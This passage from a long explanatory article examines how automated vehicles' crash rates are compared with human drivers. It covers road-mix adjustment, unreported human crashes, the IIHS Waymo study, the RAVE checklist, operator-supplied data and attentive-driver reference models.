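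The mix of roads probably explains part of the difference between the areas. Both studies left out freeways, but a wide urban area still has many fast suburban roads. Across all the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, nearly half of the Waymo crashes they judged serious enough to report to police happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. They acknowledge that Waymo's cars drove in only part of each urbanized area, but they consider the whole area a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it, and it is much easier to define.

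Correcting for injury crashes that were never reported to the police adds another 46%. The choice of years makes a smaller difference, which may partly be an artefact. The recorded human mileage for the area jumped from 8.2 billion in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed, so the rate fell. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the mileage data or a change in how the state reports it.

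The last step, from 5.82 to 6.71, is the hardest to explain. Reweighting towards the streets the cars use should raise the rate, but the size of the effect changes as the service spreads. An earlier version of Waymo's hub gave 7.91 for San Francisco. The company now lists its miles there under "San Francisco Bay Area", which suggests that the cars have moved into quieter places. Waymo may also have updated the human data. All its releases up to September 2025 used human crashes from 2022, but Waymo (2026) says the comparison covers the same period for people and cars.

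Replacing 6.71 with 1.27 would lower the expected crashes in San Francisco from 553 to 105, and the reduction across all five cities from 82% to 68%. That comparison would be unfair because Waymo's 183 crashes include injuries that were never reported to the police, so the human rate needs to include them too. Teoh and colleagues could use an uncorrected rate because they had first removed the Waymo crashes that they thought an ordinary driver would not have reported.

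### Freeways and city streets

Differences in the mix of roads can produce most of an apparent safety advantage. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash figures for its cars, separating miles driven with Autopilot from miles driven with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Goodall (2023) examined eleven quarters of these reports in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* and found that the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot than with only active safety features.

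However, drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways. In a naturalistic study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of miles driven with Autopilot and 30% of miles driven without it. Tesla did not publish separate crash rates for freeways and other roads, so Goodall used the ratio from SHRP 2, whose drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

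In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If *f* is the Autopilot crash rate on freeways, then:

0.93 × *f* + 0.07 × 2.01 × *f* = 23.9, so *f* ≈ 22.3

The rate on other roads is then about 44.9. SHRP 2 drivers did 28% of their driving on freeways, and with that mix the Autopilot rate becomes:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 ≈ 38.6

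The same calculation raises the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted rate is higher with Autopilot than without it.

This is a form of direct standardisation, but it takes the difference between road types from SHRP 2, and Goodall had to assume that the same ratio held for Teslas with and without Autopilot. The figures for road use came from only 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven largely around Boston, although studies of similar systems in other cars found similar shares. The remaining 10% is therefore uncertain, and some of it may come from drivers' choices on the freeway itself. They often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, which is riskier than staying in a lane. Tesla counts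 a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before the impact, which covers only some of these cases.

Tesla reported miles between crashes, which are harder to compare than crashes per mile. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while going from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by a quarter, although both add 250,000 miles.

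Where automated cars are driven can also make them look worse than they are. Goodall's earlier study, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used California reports on self-driving tests between 2014 and 2020. Other drivers hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for SHRP 2 drivers after weighting for age. But developers tested mostly in busy places, where SHRP 2 drivers were also hit more often, at 6.6 times per million miles in dense urban areas and 7.6 in business or industrial districts.

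Goodall estimated the miles in each setting from the random stretches of uneventful driving in SHRP 2. If a fifth of the stretches were rural, a fifth of the miles counted as rural. But the stretches are a sample of driving time, and drivers cover less distance in an hour of city traffic than in an hour on a freeway. The method therefore probably overstates urban miles and understates the human crash rate in urban areas.

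The gap narrowed by different amounts for the two main developers. Waymo, which tested mostly along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. That is 2.9 times the overall human rate but only 1.4 times the rate in business districts, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, still more than six times the human urban rate. The human urban rate is based on about five crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 16.0, and few places in the country are as dense as San Francisco. Goodall could not rule out that the surroundings alone explained Cruise's rate.

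These were test cars, usually with a person on board to take over. Teoh and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2024, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

### Adjusting for too much

These adjustments mostly remove differences that have little to do with how well the machine drives. For example, Tesla's drivers decide when to use Autopilot, and Waymo says its mix of driving largely reflects what its riders ask for. But a machine can also face less risk because it drives well, and adjusting for that difference understates how well it drives.

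Suppose that people and a robotaxi make the same journeys. People drive half their miles on busy roads, where they have 6 crashes per million miles, and half on quiet roads, where they have 2, so their overall rate is 4. The robotaxi is as safe as they are on each type of road, but it plans its routes so that only a tenth of its miles are on busy roads. Its overall rate is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, which is 40% lower. Standardising by type of road reweights the human rate to the robotaxi's mix of roads, which also gives 2.4, so the robotaxi's advantage disappears. That result is wrong here, because the robotaxi's passengers reach the same places with fewer crashes, but it would be right if the company had confined its service to a quiet suburb.

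The unadjusted rate per mile isn't quite right either. If the quieter routes are 20% longer, the robotaxi has 2.4 × 1.2 = 2.88 crashes on trips that take human drivers a million miles. That is 28% fewer crashes than human drivers have on the same trips, and a rate per trip would show this.

A rate per encounter has the same weakness as an adjustment for road type. A driver who leaves a long gap and slows down early has fewer close encounters, but the rate doesn't reflect this benefit.

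Adjustment can also hide faults. In the California tests, other drivers hit moving automated cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars in urban or business districts. The automated cars' higher overall rate came from being hit while stationary, 8.9 times per million miles compared with 1.8 for human-driven cars in business districts. Dividing by the number of stops might make the automated cars look better. But Goodall suspected that if their behaviour contributed, it was through when and where they stopped, in which case dividing by stops could hide part of the problem.

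It is harder to decide how to account for driving that a machine avoids. If a robotaxi service shuts down in heavy rain, some of its passengers will presumably travel with human drivers instead, and any crashes will be added to the human record. A fair comparison would therefore adjust for the weather in which the cars don't operate, but not for a dangerous junction that they avoid on the way to the same destination.

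## Which events go unrecorded, and how can two records be made comparable?

Choosing the right exposure doesn't help if many of one side's events go unrecorded. Companies that run automated cars have had to report almost every contact, while fewer than half of human crashes enter police records. California has required these companies to report even minor crashes since 2014, a rule that once made Google's cars look dangerous. In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes of automated cars anywhere in the country. Until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact, according to Teoh and colleagues. The reports they read include events that few drivers would call the police about, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park and a parking gate's arm hitting a car.

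Records of computer work may be just as lopsided. An AI agent's log can hold every command it ran, while a programmer's mistake may be recorded only if somebody notices it and writes it down.

### How many crashes do people leave out?

The standard American figures come from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023).

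| Crashes in 2019 | In police records (millions) | Missing (millions) | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4.39 | 6.50 | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 | 1.04 | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 0.03 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6.65 | 7.55 | 53.2% |

Police records are less likely to miss people with worse injuries. They lacked 34% of people with minor injuries, 6% of those with serious injuries, and none of those in the two most severe non-fatal categories.

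IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that drivers may not call the police about a crash, leaving it unrecorded, sometimes because they fear a higher insurance premium. The police may also decline to file a report if the damage is below a threshold, which is $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and $3,000 in Hawaii. The 60% therefore includes crashes that drivers did report to the police.

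These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. They are based on interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. Respondents said that 36% of the vehicles damaged without injury to anyone inside had not been reported to the police. But insurers' records showed many more claims than the survey implied, and Blincoe and colleagues used them to raise the figure to 60%. They also multiplied the earlier estimate for injuries by 1.51, because it had left out other people hurt in the respondents' vehicles.

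If a share *u* of crashes is missing, multiplying the recorded count by 1 ÷ (1 − *u*) gives the full count. For injury crashes the multiplier is 1.47, close to the 46% correction in Waymo's human rate for San Francisco. For damage-only crashes it is 2.48 if 60% are missing, but 1.56 if the survey's estimate of 36% is used. A researcher could raise the human rate for damage-only crashes by more than half by choosing the higher estimate.

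### Four ways to align the records

One remedy is to scale up the count of human drivers' crashes to allow for unreported ones, as Waymo does for injuries. This assumes that the crashes people leave out resemble the minor ones that companies report, which is doubtful for the slightest contacts. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate by Kusano and colleagues that the impact changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph in 48% of Waymo's crashes. A driver might not mention such a bump to an interviewer months later, so even the scaled-up count would leave it out. The method also assumes that the national share of unreported crashes holds in each city.

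Researchers can instead count only severe outcomes, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries, but both records must be nearly complete at that severity, and the outcome must mean the same thing in each. Airbag deployments meet these conditions fairly well. Towing doesn't, because a light knock can disable an automated car's sensors, so its operator may have to tow it after a crash from which a person would drive away. Severe crashes are also rare. Among the 736 incidents that Teoh and colleagues analysed, six involved a serious injury and none a death. A low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of severe ones, because severe crashes often have different causes.

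Human crash data can also come from sources other than police reports. SHRP 2's cameras recorded crashes that no driver reported, but the study ended in 2013 and covered only six sites. Comparing a robotaxi in Phoenix with SHRP 2 drivers assumes that those drivers crashed about as often as people in Phoenix do now. Insurance claims are more current and more complete than police reports, but they still miss some crashes. In the household survey, people reported 79% of the vehicles damaged in crashes without injuries to their insurer, 64% to the police, and 15% to neither.

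The remaining option is to leave the human record unchanged and remove from the machine's record the events a person would not have reported. This works only if researchers can tell from a short written account whether an ordinary driver would have reported the event.

### What would a reasonable person have reported?

Teoh and colleagues took this last approach in their July 2026 study for IIHS. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, had each filed a report on every Cruise incident. The researchers then dropped 239 incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation, and two that were described in too little detail to judge.

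For each of the remaining 736 incidents, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors and the publicity that a company's name on the door might attract. An airbag deployment always qualified, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough on its own. Two of the three authors had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, or 22% of the 736. The share was 72% for crashes in which one vehicle hit the side of another at a right angle, and 7% for crashes while reversing.

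Only Waymo had published its mileage, so a crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Qualifying crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
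|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin's two crashes are too few to show much, since they are compatible with any underlying rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The Phoenix comparison may make Waymo look better than it should, because Arizona's low damage threshold lets more minor crashes into the human record and the main figures don't adjust for this. The overall human rate also reflects where people drove rather than where Waymo did, but standardising by city makes almost no difference, giving 192 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.33.

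The filter itself makes a very large difference. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before the researchers applied it. The published figures allow a rough comparison of several treatments of the same crashes:

| Treatment | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 372 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.83 |
| Human count scaled up | 372 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 0.82 |
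| Human count scaled up, Waymo contacts under 1 mph removed | 193 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 |
| Filter, counting "yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 0.32 |
| Filter, counting "yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.12 |

The scaled-up human rate uses Blincoe and colleagues' estimate that police records omit 55% of crashed vehicles. The third row also assumes that 48% of these contacts were below 1 mph, the same share as in Waymo's earlier crashes. Without correction, the cars seem to crash almost twice as often as people. Every correction reverses that result, but the estimated reduction ranges from 18% to 88%, so the direction of the finding is much more certain than its size.

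Waymo's cars would have needed about 203 qualifying crashes to match the human rate. For that to be the true count, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of 308 incidents, or 45%, which seems unlikely. Their standard may even have been too strict on Waymo, since a reasonable person would presumably report a crash with an injury, but real drivers often don't.

They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 16% of the incidents they had rejected, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the clear cases. The steady rise suggests that they had sorted the incidents sensibly. A count based on police involvement would come to about 180, slightly more than their 159, because it would include about 92 of the many incidents they had rejected and about 87 of those they had kept. The figures therefore don't support their conclusion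 that the police hear of even fewer crashes than their count implied.

Police may have come to some of those 92 only because a robotaxi was involved, and an officer who comes may not file a report. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes would have involved the police, giving a rate ratio of about 0.41.

### Empty cars and thin descriptions

The study's injury rate was 81% lower for Waymo than for human drivers, but some of that gap comes from empty cars rather than from driving. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes with no injury, compared with 55% of the occupied ones.

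If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, Waymo's crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29. Waymo's rate would still have been about a third of the corresponding human rate. This adjustment makes sense for comparing driving skill, but not for counting injuries on the road, because having no passengers to injure is a real benefit of empty cars.

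Teoh and colleagues say the main weakness of their study may be that their judgements were subjective. Companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description, and some had withheld the whole text. Phrases such as "minor damage" could mean a scratch or a crumpled door. The researchers also may not have picked the best report from each set of duplicates. The findings apply only to Waymo's driverless cars in those places and years, and a car that crashes less often than human drivers do is not necessarily safe.

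The method also cannot keep up with growing fleets. Another analysis covered just six more months of federal reports but required reading nearly 50% more incidents. The federal order's 2025 damage threshold will cut trivial reports, but it will not fix underreporting by drivers. Companies face penalties and bad publicity if they fail to report, so they will probably still report far more of their qualifying crashes than drivers do.

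### Why the official reports cannot rank companies

California used to publish a second record, which covered disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the automation because it has failed or because safety requires it. Companies had to report their disengagements and test mileage every year, so anyone could calculate a rate for each company. The California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, though journalists and researchers could easily mistake them for a safety ranking.

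A disengagement is partly a decision by the test driver. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have more disengagements than one that lets the car continue, even if their cars drive equally well. Companies also choose their own routes, and drivers have fewer reasons to step in in a quiet suburb than in a city centre. California's disengagement reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and cars in commercial service. They covered about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

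In April 2026 the department abolished these reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report system failures, mileage and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, in commercial service as well as in testing. They must also report hard braking during tests. Until then, the department learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news.

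The federal crash reports describe harm more directly than disengagements do, but they give no mileage. Of the 736 incidents in the IIHS study, 488 involved Waymo's cars, 141 Cruise's and 53 those of Zoox, another developer. Waymo's count may be the highest only because its cars drove the most. Cruise had the highest share of incidents serious enough to report to the police, at 35% compared with 18% for Waymo and 19% for Zoox. A company could have a high share because it had many serious crashes or because it had few trivial ones, and without mileage nobody can tell which.

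Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a record can be accurate for its purpose and still not support a comparison. NHTSA collects crash reports mainly to find defects, so a prompt, unverified report is useful and a duplicate does little harm. But unverified and duplicate reports make it harder to calculate a rate. Rule changes also complicate comparisons, since a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new damage threshold instead of better driving.

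### The RAVE checklist

By early 2024, researchers had published enough poorly matched comparisons that a group of specialists met in Washington to agree on better practice. Their RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist contains fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated cars' past crash rates with a benchmark. Seven of its fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles (four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics). The others came from IIHS, two insurers, a German crash-research organisation and three universities. Two of them, Teoh and Kidd, later wrote the IIHS study with Riexinger.

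The most demanding recommendation is to match the human and machine records before comparing them, so that both count the same events, cover the same driving conditions and use the same units. Where some bias probably remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the machine look less safe. The IIHS researchers counted their uncertain cases for this reason, and would have reported an 88% reduction if they had left them out.

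Under the checklist, researchers should preferably use outcomes they can observe directly, such as an airbag deployment, rather than ones that depend on a correction or a model. They should also give a measure of uncertainty with every estimate. Their report should include enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat the work, including the sources, each step of the analysis, a table describing both groups, and when, where and how the automated cars operated.

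It also considers the question "Is this system safer than human drivers?" too broad, because it names no outcome, place or group of drivers. A study can ask whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area, but it should then not claim anything about deaths. It says that results from cars with a safety driver on board do not carry over to driverless ones.

The checklist improves the reasoning from the data to the conclusion, but it cannot verify the data. A study could follow all fifteen recommendations and still use a false mileage figure.

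### Can operators supply their own evidence?

Waymo provides the mileage for every comparison of its driverless cars, including the IIHS study. It also writes most of the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers based their judgements on, and its employees have done many of the published analyses. Lin and colleagues see a dilemma here, because the organisation with the most complete data also has the greatest interest in the outcome.

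The Cruise case is a real example of this worry. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. California revoked the company's permit after claims that it had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

Selective analysis is harder to detect than a missing piece of video. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues concede that the risk of selective analysis grows with the amount of data. A company with many crash types, cities and time periods to choose from can wait until some of them look good and publish those. The researchers recommend that companies publish the human benchmark before their vehicles accumulate miles, fix the reporting period in advance, and submit the work to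 peer review or to outside partners, as Waymo has done with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

Their main reply is that others can check the work. Waymo publishes its mileage for each cell of the map, along with crash data that researchers can join to the federal reports. Outsiders can replace Waymo's crash rates for human drivers, exclude crashes by their own rules and see whether the result holds. The IIHS researchers did much of this. They used police records and government mileage data for human drivers, applied their own filter and still found a large reduction.

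That is strong evidence against a trick in the analysis, but it does not test the mileage, which they took from Waymo. The mileage would have to be overstated about threefold to explain the result, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. A small overstatement could still matter where the gap between Waymo and human drivers is narrower, as in San Francisco. Missing crash reports, or reports that understate a crash's severity, would have a similar effect.

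California's new rules require companies to report their mileage to the state, which makes researchers less dependent on voluntary disclosure. The United States still has no national requirement, so outside California researchers can calculate a crash rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage.

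## Which people should the machine be compared with?

A human crash rate depends on whose driving it includes, even when it comes from the same roads and the same kinds of records as the machine's. The benchmarks described so far mostly cover everyone on the road. When IIHS published its Waymo study, its president, David Harkey, pointed out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A machine could therefore beat these benchmarks and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

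SHRP 2 gives a rough idea of the difference. If distraction doubles the risk of a crash, as the study's odds ratio suggests, and people are distracted 52% of the time, their average risk, compared with undistracted driving, is:

0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 2 = 1.52

A machine that only matched the average would then crash about 1.5 times as often as the same people do when they are concentrating. Researchers have used four main comparison groups, each suited to a different question.

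| Comparison group | Question |
|---|---|
| All drivers | Would there be fewer crashes if the machine took over a typical share of today's driving? |
| People doing the same job | Does a robotaxi crash less often than a ride-hailing driver on the same streets? |
| Drivers of recent cars | Does the machine do better than a person with modern safety equipment? |
| An attentive, competent driver | Would someone who was paying attention have avoided this crash? |

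Evaluators might compare a coding agent with all programmers, those doing the same job, those with the same automated checks, or a careful engineer who is neither tired nor rushed.

### Ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco

A robotaxi most directly replaces a person who drives passengers for a living. Between 2016 and 2018, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) worked with General Motors, Cruise and Virginia Tech to record such drivers in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data could not provide a suitable rate for this kind of city driving.

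Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles of driving in the city, excluding some faster roads. UMTRI had the larger fleet, and Virginia Tech had a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, so the researchers could compare what each method detected. Cruise developed the statistical model that combined the two sets of records and corrected for missed crashes.

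The ride-hailing drivers' crash rate is 11 times San Francisco's police-reported rate of 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles, presumably because the instruments recorded so many minor knocks. It is also 2.4 times the SHRP 2 rate of 27.4. The gap is much smaller for crashes at level 2 or above, with 11.8 per million miles for the ride-hailing drivers and 8.8 for the SHRP 2 drivers, although the two studies defined the levels slightly differently. These figures don't show that ride-hailing drivers are worse than other drivers, because SHRP 2 drivers also used freeways and quiet suburban roads, and the San Francisco study had no comparison group of private drivers on the same streets.

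Cruise first compared its driverless cars with an approximate benchmark it derived from the national average. It then replaced this with the ride-hailing rate and added two narrower rates of its own. One was the rate of 11.8 per million miles for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which it calculated from 66 crashes. The other covered crashes to which the driver was the main contributor. Cruise assumed these made up half the crashes, which gave 32.5 per million miles.

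Cruise justified its assumption of one-half by noting that 13.2 million crashes in the United States in 2021 involved 23.6 million vehicles. If exactly one vehicle was mainly responsible for each crash, the share would be 13.2 ÷ 23.6, or 56%, and the human rate would be 36.3. Using one-half therefore probably made Cruise's cars look slightly worse than they should. A bigger problem is that someone must also judge who was responsible for each of the machine's crashes, and a company has an obvious interest in the answer.

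### Drivers of recent cars

Part of a robotaxi's advantage could come from being a new car. Many human drivers have older cars without automatic emergency braking, so comparing robotaxis with all human drivers measures differences in equipment as well as in driving.

Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this in *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles*, which compares insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with two human benchmarks, one for all drivers and one for drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the drivers of these newer cars, according to Waymo (2024). The study counted third-party liability claims, which other people bring against a driver's insurer, so it mostly measures crashes for which the driver may be to blame, whereas the IIHS study counted crashes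 regardless of fault.

The separate benchmark does not isolate the effect of the equipment, because people who drive new cars may also differ in age, income or habits. But the choice of benchmark hardly matters when the reductions are this large. If drivers of new cars made a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, a 90% reduction relative to them would be a 92% reduction relative to all drivers. It would matter a lot for a machine with a smaller advantage, because a 10% reduction relative to drivers of new cars would be a 28% reduction relative to all drivers.

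The fairer of the two groups also depends on the period the comparison covers. All drivers are the right group for estimating how robotaxis affect today's crash total. But human-driven cars get better equipment every year, so a robotaxi company that plans to expand over the next decade will replace cars more like those in the newer group.

### Building an attentive driver from recordings

Police and insurance records can't supply a crash rate for people who were paying attention throughout, but Goodall proposed in 2021 that it could be calculated from naturalistic recordings by leaving out risky driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, object that people who give up one risky habit may take up another. They cite an analysis by Flannagan and colleagues in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing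 something else distracting. Eliminating phone use would therefore prevent fewer crashes than a comparison with perfectly attentive driving suggests.

Waymo instead modelled how an attentive person would respond to a particular emergency. It calls this reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, since even careful people sometimes look away.

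The model needs a response time, but a fixed one would be misleading. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) discusses an influential proposal of 1.25 seconds for responding to brake lights. In experiments, however, average response times to a braking car ahead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the circumstances, chiefly the gap between the cars, explained 88% of the variation between studies. It is also often unclear when to start timing the response. For example, a driver approaching a red light already expects the car in front to brake, so its brake lights don't require a sudden response.

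Engström and colleagues start the clock at the moment of surprise. For each recorded conflict, reviewers marked three points:

1. The surprise begins when something visible contradicts what the driver would have expected, such as the car ahead braking on an open freeway.
2. The surprise is complete when the danger is clear. For a car ahead, the researchers set this at the point where its image in the driver's eye widens by 0.05 radians per second.
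3. The response begins when the driver starts to brake hard or steer away.

The time between the first two points is the ramp-up time. From 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in SHRP 2, Engström and colleagues estimated, in seconds:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

An attentive driver takes 0.63 seconds to respond to an instantaneous surprise, and about 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become clear.

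The 36 events came from 60 that the researchers examined closely. They removed 14 in which the driver looked away from the road, one with a sleepy driver, five in which the driver didn't respond, and four for technical reasons. If some of the drivers who didn't respond were looking at the road, removing them makes the reference driver quicker than attentive people are. Attentive people also vary a good deal. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response time between events, yet NIEON uses a single response time for each situation.

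The researchers then checked the formula against four experiments in driving simulators, and it explained 62% of the variation in their average response times. It did worst in the experiment where the danger developed most slowly, predicting an average of 2.36 seconds when people took 3.16. The test was demanding because three of the experiments had longer ramp-up times than any in the SHRP 2 sample, but four averages are limited evidence for judging a model.

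A formula for one kind of conflict doesn't necessarily apply to another. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) finds that drivers who see an oncoming car wait before responding, for a time that depends on how close the car is, how uncertain they are about what it will do, and how much room they have to escape. Waymo has defined the start and end of surprise separately for each type of conflict and used further naturalistic data to estimate the response times.

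### Testing the attentive driver in fatal crashes

After the response time, NIEON takes evasive action by braking at up to 8.3 m/s², a level it reaches in under 0.3 seconds. The simulation also tests swerving left and right while braking. The limits on braking and sideways acceleration come from what people did in recorded emergencies.

Scanlon and colleagues used fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs its service. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them. After excluding vehicles and roads that didn't suit Waymo's system, the researchers had 72 crashes in which it could replace one or other of the drivers, giving 91 simulations.

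In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict. It did not repeat the action, so no crash followed. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and neither braking nor steering could have prevented the crash. The software avoided a crash in another 20 by slowing early, without an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers also ran NIEON in the remaining 16, which were emergencies.

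Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all six cases that NIEON failed to avoid. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

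The NIEON reference driver sets a higher standard than the original drivers in the fatal crashes, many of whom were impaired, but the comparison tests only the last few seconds. NIEON took over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefited from the software's earlier caution. The experiment therefore can't show whether a careful person would have got into fewer emergencies. Waymo also built the reference driver, the simulator and the software it was testing, so other researchers would need to repeat the comparison with their own tools to rule out choices that favoured the company.

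### The "competent and careful" driver in UN rules

Regulators have made a similar imaginary driver part of the law. UN Regulation 157 requires systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway without the driver's involvement to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines being careful as recognising a risk in time, and being competent as handling the car well once the situation is critical. The survey also warns that a driver who is too careful holds up traffic.

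The regulation offers two computer models to help decide which crashes such a person could have prevented. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both on cut-ins, where a slower car moves abruptly into the lane ahead. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's.

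One model has a fixed delay. It begins to react when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and 1.15 seconds later it brakes if the time to collision is under two seconds. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their current speed and course. The other model uses fuzzy logic, which grades risk instead of applying a single cut-off. It predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger.

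| Result in 38 near-crashes | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy-logic model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the person | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In 24 of the 38 events, a driver who did nothing would have crashed. The fixed-delay model crashed in three of these, all involving a car that moved across quickly. Its delay is the same for a sudden swerve as for a gentle drift, which is the weakness of fixed response times that Engström and colleagues describe. The fuzzy-logic model avoided every crash, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

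The test was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had chosen only near-crashes, so every human driver in the sample had avoided a crash. This probably explains little of the result, since only three of the 685 cut-ins from which they drew the sample had ended in a crash. The drivers were not an elite group either. Two-thirds were under 35, and the researchers had excluded events involving distraction but had not selected drivers for skill. A model of a competent and careful driver should do at least as well as these people did.

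Errors in a benchmark driver model could affect which systems regulators approve. If the model reacts too slowly, it classifies some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, so a system that has those crashes could still pass. If it brakes at every small movement, it sets a standard that careful people wouldn't meet. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes before putting them into regulations, and suggest considering Waymo's surprise-based approach.

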